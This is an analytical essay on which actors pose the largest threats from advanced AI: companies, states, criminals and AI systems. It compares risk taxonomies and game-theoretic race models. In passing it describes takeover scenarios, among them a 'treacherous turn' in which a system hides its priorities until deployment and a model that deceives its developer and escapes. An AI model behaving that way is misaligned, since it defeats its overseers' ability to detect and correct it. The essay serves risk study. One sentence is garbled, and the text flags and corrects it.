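# Which Actors Pose the Largest Threats from Advanced AI: Companies, States, Criminals and Others in Takeover Analysis

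## What an analysis of threat actors asks

Analysts of threat actors in artificial intelligence (AI) try to identify which actors could cause a catastrophe involving advanced AI, and which of them are the most worrying. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a society or larger. A threat actor is any person, organisation, state or AI system whose conduct could cause such harm, intentionally or not. This definition is broader than the one in computer security, where a threat actor is usually an attacker, because some of the feared harm would come from actors who never wanted it, such as a company that shortens its safety tests to keep up with a rival.

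Which policies make sense depends heavily on which actors pose the largest threat. Someone who fears terrorists most will want only a few well-guarded organisations to have the most capable AI, since a terrorist could get hold of any further copy. If the main fear is company chiefs or presidents, it makes more sense to share that AI widely, because a leader whose AI nobody else can match has fewer people to fear. Each policy increases the other risk, so the disagreement over whether AI should be closely held or shared is largely about which actor to fear. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, lists who will develop advanced AI, and how they will use it, among the facts that determine which policies are appropriate.

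### Basic terms

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the obvious target for theft because anyone with the file that stores them can run the model, given enough computers.

Some developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse, refuse requests or close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies. The research institute IISD, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, says misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

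Computing power, or compute, is the main physical input. The same kinds of chip are used to train a model and to run it for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and serving its roughly one billion users on the other. It measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A developer with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Compute also limits how many copies of a model an actor can run, even when actors hold identical weights. A gang with a stolen model and a few rented servers can run a handful of copies, while a developer with a million chips can run enough to have something closer to a workforce.

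Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals that people intended for it. This is difficult because developers have to express those goals through instructions and rewards, which a system can satisfy literally while defeating their purpose. Alignment does not determine whose intentions the system serves, and a would-be dictator would find a perfectly aligned system more useful than a faulty one.

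### Four outcomes, four different suspects

Published taxonomies divide AI risk in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible: people who use AI to do harm (misuse), AI systems that pursue goals nobody wanted (misalignment), or the interplay of many actors and systems, none of whom intended the result (systemic risk). When ranking actors, it helps to start from the end state instead, because the ranking depends on the end state.

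AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes. The main threat actors are the systems themselves, followed closely by the frontier developers, who decide how to train and test them and when to release them. Criminal gangs matter little unless they steal a model and remove its safeguards. One route to takeover that Grey and Segerie describe is the "treacherous turn", in which a system looks aligned during training but shows other priorities once it is deployed and has enough capability.

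In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate control of a state or of the world. The suspects are people already close to power: heads of government, commanders, company executives, and insiders with authorised access to models or code. They need AI that others lack. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, bases much of its argument on how many people large projects require. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such projects have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but someone who commands an AI workforce does not.

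The threat of a mass-casualty attack comes from a different set of actors, above all non-state actors (people or groups acting for no government) and states that want a deniable weapon. Grey and Segerie argue that designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, but that a single motivated person with AI help might one day manage it. If so, the number of people who could carry out such an attack matters more than the power of any one of them. The developer is still involved, as the supplier of the AI.

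The fourth outcome, gradual loss of human influence, may have no culprit. Firms replace workers with AI, governments come to draw their revenue from AI companies rather than employed taxpayers, officials rely on AI advice, and at each step the people involved do what seems sensible. Grey and Segerie write that responsibility "becomes diffuse across many actors and systems". An analyst who insists on naming an offender will either miss this outcome or blame the largest company for it.

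These outcomes can overlap. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story in which a US company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The government then gathers the industry under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, executives at Apex and one other company steer every major decision through those systems. They could seize control openly but don't need to. The story is a human takeover because these executives end up in control, but it is also a slow loss of influence, with no coup and no date on which anyone lost power. An analyst who looks only for military coups would miss it.

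The ranking of threat actors also depends on how much harm an analysis sets as its threshold. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people), and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. They count everyone affected, not only those killed, so economic collapse after mass unemployment can qualify. An attack that killed fifty thousand people in one city would fall far below their threshold for catastrophe, although most governments would treat it as the worst event in decades. Lone attackers and terrorist groups rank higher under a lower threshold, but if only permanent loss counts, they rank below actors who could hold on to power for generations.

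### Who can build and run frontier AI in late 2026

Few organisations can train a model at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the contest at the very top as one among three US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, belong to the next group. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the five were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents, give a sense of scale:

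| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide enough that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. They are also a year old, and OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025.

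China, by contrast, has dozens of companies with competitive models, by Gul's count. They include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, as well as younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Some came from other industries. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. A list of frontier developers can therefore miss a company that becomes a serious contender a year later. Gul's account is also evidence against treating "China" as a single actor, since these companies compete as hard with one another as with American companies.

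How far behind they are is disputed. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), by Bloomberg Businessweek reporters, describes a gap that is closing fast and says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model in July at a fraction of the price. The reporters also had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, which cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The test gives a good idea of what an ordinary buyer can get cheaply, but little idea of who has the most capable models, since most of the models completed the task.

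By the end of November the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any public model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, the highest from China. Part of that gap may come from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. The estimates that Tom's Hardware collects put China three to nine months behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Chinese models have stayed months behind throughout and that talk of China "catching up" mistakes resources for capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but its developers lack advanced chips and memory. On the general measures,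 Qian's argument seems to me a sound corrective to claims of parity, and the November scores support it.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "On general measures of capability the November scores support Qian."*

The lag matters for threat analysis mainly because some of the strongest Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, are open-weight. If these models trail by six to nine months, capabilities that only three US companies have today may be available in a downloadable model within a year.

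Running a model takes far fewer resources than training one, and access varies by model. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI restricted it to approved security customers. Anyone with a payment card can use Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. Small open-weight models that run on a personal computer, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, score about 20 on an index where Fable 5.2 scores 65.

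A few companies supply the developers with compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. The other large cloud companies depend mostly on Nvidia.

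States can reach the developers through those suppliers. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre changes its customers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators also want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Meituan's model shows one limit of this power, since its developers used no Nvidia hardware.

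### Four questions for every actor

An analyst can compare such unlike actors by asking the same things of each.

**What could it do?** An actor's means include the models, compute, money and skill it has now, and what it could plausibly buy, download or steal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as placing AI companies in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He cites their data centres, models, expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. These are all means, so they show that a company could do great harm but not whether it would.

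**Why would the actor cause harm?** A terrorist has a motive. A company more often has an incentive, such as the revenue it would lose by releasing a model late, and an AI system has whatever goals its training produced. An actor with no wish to harm anyone can still score high on this question if its ordinary interests push it towards causing harm.

**What could stop the actor?** Checks include laws, rivals, suppliers who can cut the actor off, and subordinates who refuse orders. These checks need reassessing as AI improves, because it may remove some of them, such as the need for a large and willing staff.

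**What has it done?** An actor's record is the firmest of the four kinds of evidence, but also the most limited. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but there is no such record of AI takeovers, and the worst outcomes would leave no chance to learn from them. A clean record also tells us little about an actor that has only just acquired the ability to do harm.

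Nvidia is an example of how the questions work together. It sells the chips on which most of the industry depends, so its means are large, though indirect. Its incentive is to sell more of them, and export law is the main check. Its record includes sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat reports that US officials opened an investigation in 2024, that Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Nvidia's sales decisions help determine what several other actors could do, though none of this makes the company itself likely to cause a catastrophe.

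## Drawing up the list of actors

An analyst can assess means, motive, checks and record only for actors they have thought to list. Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk that could serve as a starting point, but most sort harms or causes, so the analyst has to work out the actors. Four of the taxonomies differ so much in how they assign responsibility that they lead to different lists.

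### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort AI harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unit, and whether they acted deliberately. Their decision tree starts from a society-scale harm caused by AI technology and has five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. A "no" to any of the first four ends the sorting, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

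1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of *diffusion of responsibility* (Type 1). In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected* (Type 2). In one of the paper's invented stories, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
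3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected* (Type 3). The example is an email assistant with a vast number of users. It learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending each other, and it takes years for everyone to notice.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed *wilful indifference* (Type 4), allowing harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Here the story is about a company whose automated testing wins users by creating problems that only its own tools can solve. Employees object, an outside auditor cannot make sense of the system, and the company carries on.
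5. Were the creators primarily state actors? If not, the harm is *criminal weaponization* (Type 5), and if so, *state weaponization* (Type 6).

The method comes from safety engineering. An engineer draws a fault tree by putting the failure to be avoided at the root and testing a condition at each branch. If the answers at each branch cover every possibility, the end points together cover every way the failure could happen. The branches here are yes-or-no questions, which meet that requirement, so any societal-scale harm from AI has a place in the tree.

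Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be as exhaustive as their taxonomy but would have no analytical value.

By that standard, the question about a unified group is worth asking. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators expected or intended, and Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge for cases in which no single creator had an intention to examine. They criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. An analyst who starts with a list of suspects could easily overlook the flash crash, or the "production web" of automated companies in another of Critch and Russell's stories.

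The tree is less helpful when users cause the harm. One example Critch and Russell give of criminal weaponization (Type 5) is someone adapting delivery-drone software to carry explosives. But the people who wrote that software meant no harm, and the tree places the "unexpected repurposing" of a research prototype under Type 2. The drone case belongs under Type 5 only if whoever modified the software counts as a new creator.

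Type 5 is also much broader than its name suggests. It covers every harm intended by creators who are not state actors, so a chief executive who built a model to overthrow a government by force would fall in the same category as a street gang. AI systems do not appear as actors in the tree. If a model deceived its developer and escaped, the case would fall under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the developer had expected.

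### Torres on agents and tools

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that scholars of human extinction had studied dangerous technologies closely but mentioned their potential users, such as "psychopaths" or "terrorists", only in passing. Because a technology destroys nothing until some agent uses it, Torres argued for studying the two together, as an "agent-tool coupling". If world X has many species-destroying technologies but its inhabitants are almost never violent, and world Y has one such technology and a warlike population, counting only the tools would make X look more dangerous, although Y is more likely to destroy itself.

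Torres then separates "terror", in which the agent wants the catastrophe, from "error", in which the agent causes it by accident. To identify the agents of terror, Torres asks who would press a button that ended the world. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else to die and accept their own death. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world or rule it. An agent could have less extreme motives for permanently crippling civilisation.

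Five kinds of agent remain: superintelligent AI, "idiosyncratic actors" with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Rogue states are on the list mainly because one might impose a lasting global tyranny.

Torres's list includes no companies. The closest it gets is a remark that programmers who deliberately made a superintelligence hostile would count as agential risks, even though the machine would be the immediate cause. Torres says the list is not exhaustive, but companies are missing because of the method. The button test identifies only malicious actors, and a company that cut corners to meet a deadline would never press the button. Torres also thinks that far more agents could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose, but the five types describe only the second group, so the list leaves out most of the people Torres considers capable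 of causing the harm.

### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race is a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control over to them. Organizational risks are accidents in the organizations that build and run AI. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control, a cause internal to the technology.

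Hendrycks and colleagues propose different remedies for each source of risk. For malicious use, they propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For the AI race, they propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They propose audits and information security for organizational risks, and technical research for rogue AIs.

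This makes the scheme convenient for choosing measures but awkward for listing actors, since a race is a situation rather than an actor. One developer could be a competitor in the race, an accident-prone organisation and the maker of a rogue AI in the same year.

Some of the category boundaries may also surprise an analyst. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss recklessness under malicious use, giving the example of a research team that openly releases a model with biological skills in the hope of saving lives. They count model theft as an organizational risk because it exploits the developer's poor security. They put governments that use AI for censorship and mass surveillance in the same malicious-use category as bioterrorists, although almost no measure would stop both.

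### What the MIT repository counts

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected existing taxonomies of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their database, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They had enough information to code 86% of these by three causal factors: the entity whose decision or action causes the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the AI is deployed.

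| Factor | Share of coded risks |
| --- | --- |
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unspecified 25% |

In the first version of the database, AI systems accounted for 51% of the risks and humans for 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The database keeps growing, and MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the addition of nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in a single release. The shares may have moved only because the newer documents cover different topics, so the change doesn't show that AI systems have become less dangerous relative to people.

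The percentages are also a poor guide to who is most dangerous today. Slattery and colleagues recorded neither likelihood nor severity, so a plagiarised essay and a pandemic can each count as one risk. A risk that many frameworks mention is counted many times. One reviewer coded each risk, following the wording of the source document, and the shares therefore measure how writers on AI risk tend to phrase those risks. The "human" category is also very broad, and includes terrorists, government ministers and careless engineers.

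The definition of intent matters even more for an analyst of actors. In the repository, a risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which could cover a company that foresaw harm and went ahead for revenue. Critch and Russell would put the same company under wilful indifference because it did not intend to harm anyone. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the company and still reach opposite findings on intent.

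### One invented case under all four schemes

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is about to release a new model. Its testers find a simple trick that gets round the model's safeguards against hacking, and they warn that attackers could use it to do widespread damage. A foreign rival is due to launch the same week, so the managers keep to the schedule and plan to fix the flaw later. The government is worried about the same rival and has waived the safety test Larkfield would normally have to pass. A criminal gang then uses the model to write malware and extort money from power companies. The malware spreads much further than the gang planned, and tens of millions of people lose electricity for weeks.

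Using Critch and Russell's tree, the analyst blames Larkfield. Larkfield is a unified creator that expected its model to matter, knew of a substantial risk and did not intend any harm, so the case is Type 4. The gang does not appear in the answer because it did not create the model.

Under Torres's approach, the actor is the gang, because it used the tool. A blackout lasting weeks is far below Torres's threshold of existential catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies. The gang wanted money and caused a national disaster by accident, so this is a case of error, and the gang does not fit any of the five types. Larkfield was at most a distant cause.

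Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the gang's attack is malicious use. The release and the waiver that made it possible both came from competition with the foreign rival, so the analyst would trace them to the AI race. This is the only one of the four schemes that has an obvious place for the government's conduct, but it treats the government as one more competitor under pressure.

A coder for the MIT repository would probably enter "human" for the entity, since the managers, the officials and the gang are all people, and that entry would not distinguish between them. The timing would be post-deployment. The intent would likely be "other", which Slattery and colleagues use when a risk fits more than one level, because the gang meant to extort money but nobody meant to black out the country.

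Small changes to the story change who or what gets the blame. If the testers' warning had never reached the managers, Critch and Russell's tree would lead to Type 3, an honest mistake. If the gang had stolen the model before its release, Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to discuss the theft under organizational risks. And if a framework had described the same danger as "the model gives attackers working code", the repository's coder might well have entered "AI".

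### Choices the analyst has to make

Most of these disagreements come from decisions each scheme's designers made early on. An analyst drawing up a list has to make the same decisions and would do better to make them openly.

One choice is whether to list an institution or the people inside it. Critch and Russell treat a company as a single actor, but Larkfield's testers and managers wanted different things, and a single entry for Larkfield would not show who overruled whom. Listing every employee would be excessive. A workable rule is to give people their own entry if they could cause the harm without the organisation's knowledge or against its wishes. An engineer who can copy the model weights meets that test, as does a chief executive the board cannot restrain. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* allows for both levels by listing actors "such as or within" AI companies.

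Whether to list creators or users is harder to settle by rule. Creators are few, easy to identify and able to fix a flaw for every user at once, so it makes sense to start with them. But users supply the motive in any deliberate attack. A list of only one group would have missed half of the Larkfield case, and even a list of both would have omitted the ministry that waived the test. The governance review catalogues actors who could improve AI governance, including hardware suppliers, cloud services, universities, standards bodies, international organisations and the media. An analyst can go through the same catalogue and ask what harm each of them could cause or allow. The analyst will quickly rule out most of them, but should keep a regulator that can remove a safety check.

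Analysts also have to decide how to treat negligence, because the category they choose tends to determine the remedy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities and securing models against theft, and unintentional harm with clearer accountability and the study of past failures. Larkfield's managers fall between the two, since they accepted a danger they did not want. In a case like theirs, recording what the actor knew and what it stood to gain is more informative than labeling the case "intentional" or "accidental". The evidence will often be in internal messages that no outsider has seen, so analysts may not know whether a real case belongs to Type 3 or Type 4 until a court or a whistleblower reveals the messages.

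Analyses differ on when an AI system counts as an actor. Torres treats an AI system as a tool until it reaches human-level intelligence, and as an agent after that. Slattery and colleagues don't require human-level intelligence, and code a risk as caused by AI whenever the source describing it attributes the harm to a system's decision or action.

The argument for listing AI systems is that they may do things that neither their developers nor their users wanted, and that prosecution or lost revenue, which deter people, may have no effect on them. The main objection is that blaming the system can excuse the people who trained and released it. I think this is a reason to list both the system and those people, and to note that one depends on the other. Larkfield's model did what the gang asked, so it was a tool in that attack. If it had attacked the power companies without being asked, it would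 have needed its own entry beside Larkfield's.

Some harms will still have no actor to list. Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks do not clearly have one. One of the older schemes in Chin's survey includes an explicit category for catastrophes not caused by any agent. An analyst can likewise include an entry on the list for harms with no responsible actor.

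### How a bad list shows itself

Double counting is the easiest fault to detect, because the entries add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a Larkfield-style blackout has a 2% chance of happening each year and requires the flawed release, the waiver and the gang together. An analyst might reasonably enter 2% beside each of the three, since removing any one would prevent the blackout. Adding the entries gives 6%, three times the true risk. The same error occurs when an analyst lists China, Chinese developers and open-weight models separately and adds them up as though they were independent threats.

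Insiders left off the list are harder to notice, because none of the four schemes has a category for them. If a Larkfield engineer had sold the gang a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, an analyst using Critch and Russell's tree would look at the company, and one using the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues would look at its weak security. The repository's coder would enter "human". Torres's five types have no obvious place for an engineer who did it for money. To find insiders, an analyst can ask, for each organisation on the list, who could use the access they already have to act in its name or without its knowledge.

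A third warning sign is an entry for "rogue actors". Torres applies the word "rogue" to states, Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to AI systems, and others use it for lone terrorists or disloyal officers. A hostile government has territory to lose and an army to defend it, a lone attacker may have neither, and an AI system might run as thousands of copies. One account of means, motive, checks and record couldn't fit them all, so the entry needs to be split. The word also leads analysts to suspect outsiders and rule-breakers. Larkfield released its model on schedule and with the government's permission, so an analyst looking for rogue actors would have missed it.

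## Assessing AI companies and the race between them

Larkfield's managers never wanted a blackout, and few analysts think that any real AI company wants a catastrophe. Many still rank companies as the largest threat or close to it, because companies have the most capable systems and decide how to test, guard and release them. A company that takes more care than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them, while most of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its investors.

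How much care a company takes therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have built mathematical models of this since at least 2013, and in 2026 they have a first chance to compare the models with how companies actually behave.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

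Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the maximum capability µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If µ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but if µ is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

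Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*).

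The table gives the results for this case and two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability *x* and one in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The symbol Δ stands for the gap in capability between the two most capable teams.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
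| Their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + 1 |

In an example of the last row, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives it a score of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.4, but it would then have only a 40% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it. Both options are worth 0.4, so the follower has no reason to reduce its safety. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being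 overtaken, and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 60%.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability µ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
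| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

These percentages illustrate the formulas and don't measure real-world risk, so only the way they change matters. In the first row, two bitter rivals who know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the risk is 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A team that knows nothing has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against the danger of winning with an unsafe system, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

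The third row is an exception, because when enmity and µ are both low, two teams that know everything run less risk than two teams that each know only their own capability. Adding a third team to the first example raises the risk in all three columns. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high.

### What later models change

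The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see what the other does and continuously adjust their speed, including pausing at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

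Whether the two firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Among strategies that depend on the current state of the race, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) is the only one when the risk is high. Both are possible in between. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half of top speed. Firms that keep pace with safety get only 10% growth, so racing together is more profitable unless it adds a hazard of at least about 10% a year. In this model, two entirely selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves, but only if they believe the danger to their own profits is large.

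Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the result about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a long lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat on a slower pace. Visibility makes a slower pace easier to maintain because each firm can respond to the other's moves. The teams in the 2013 model cannot do this, but real companies can and do, so the newer result is probably the better guide for a rule on disclosure.

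The size of the danger matters in other models too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two developers must each be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 points each. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so a developer with a safe rival does better by being unsafe unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 51%. Below that level both developers end up unsafe, and above about 92% both end up safe. In between, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects its rival to do. These thresholds depend on the payoffs the designers chose. In the experiment itself, falling behind pushed players into unsafe development.

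It also matters who bears the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers who skip safety work save money and move faster, but the risk falls only on them. That assumption fits a failed product better than a catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe at any one company ruins them all, so each company bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

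Gan models three companies over the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research, it lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. Gan takes the racing figures as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition at whatever level would make companies choose that speed. The model therefore can't show that companies race this fast. If they did, competition would have to explain most of their hurry, because in the model impatience and the shared danger account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed.

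Gan also finds that if one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting speed, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. If that is even roughly right, a company can do a lot of safety research and still add greatly to the danger by moving fast.

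Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this premise. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster, makes opponents more likely to race, and may gain less than advocates expect, so it may not serve even a selfish actor. Companies can misjudge these payoffs, and one that overestimates the gains from winning will race even when it would be better off waiting.

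### Company conduct in 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence for the race model is that several frontier developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to defined danger levels. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

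Anthropic's new condition looks much like the last row of the formula table, where the leader's precautions grow with its lead and fall to zero in a tie. This doesn't make the revision dishonest, since a company that expects its rivals to carry on regardless may sincerely think that pausing alone would achieve nothing. In the model, precautions shrink even when every company is honest, as long as the companies respond sensibly to each other.

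Other conduct also fits a race. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. When leading companies endorsed the idea of a joint slowdown, none offered to go first. They also release models close together. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same few weeks of November 2026, with Anthropic's stock market debut in the middle.

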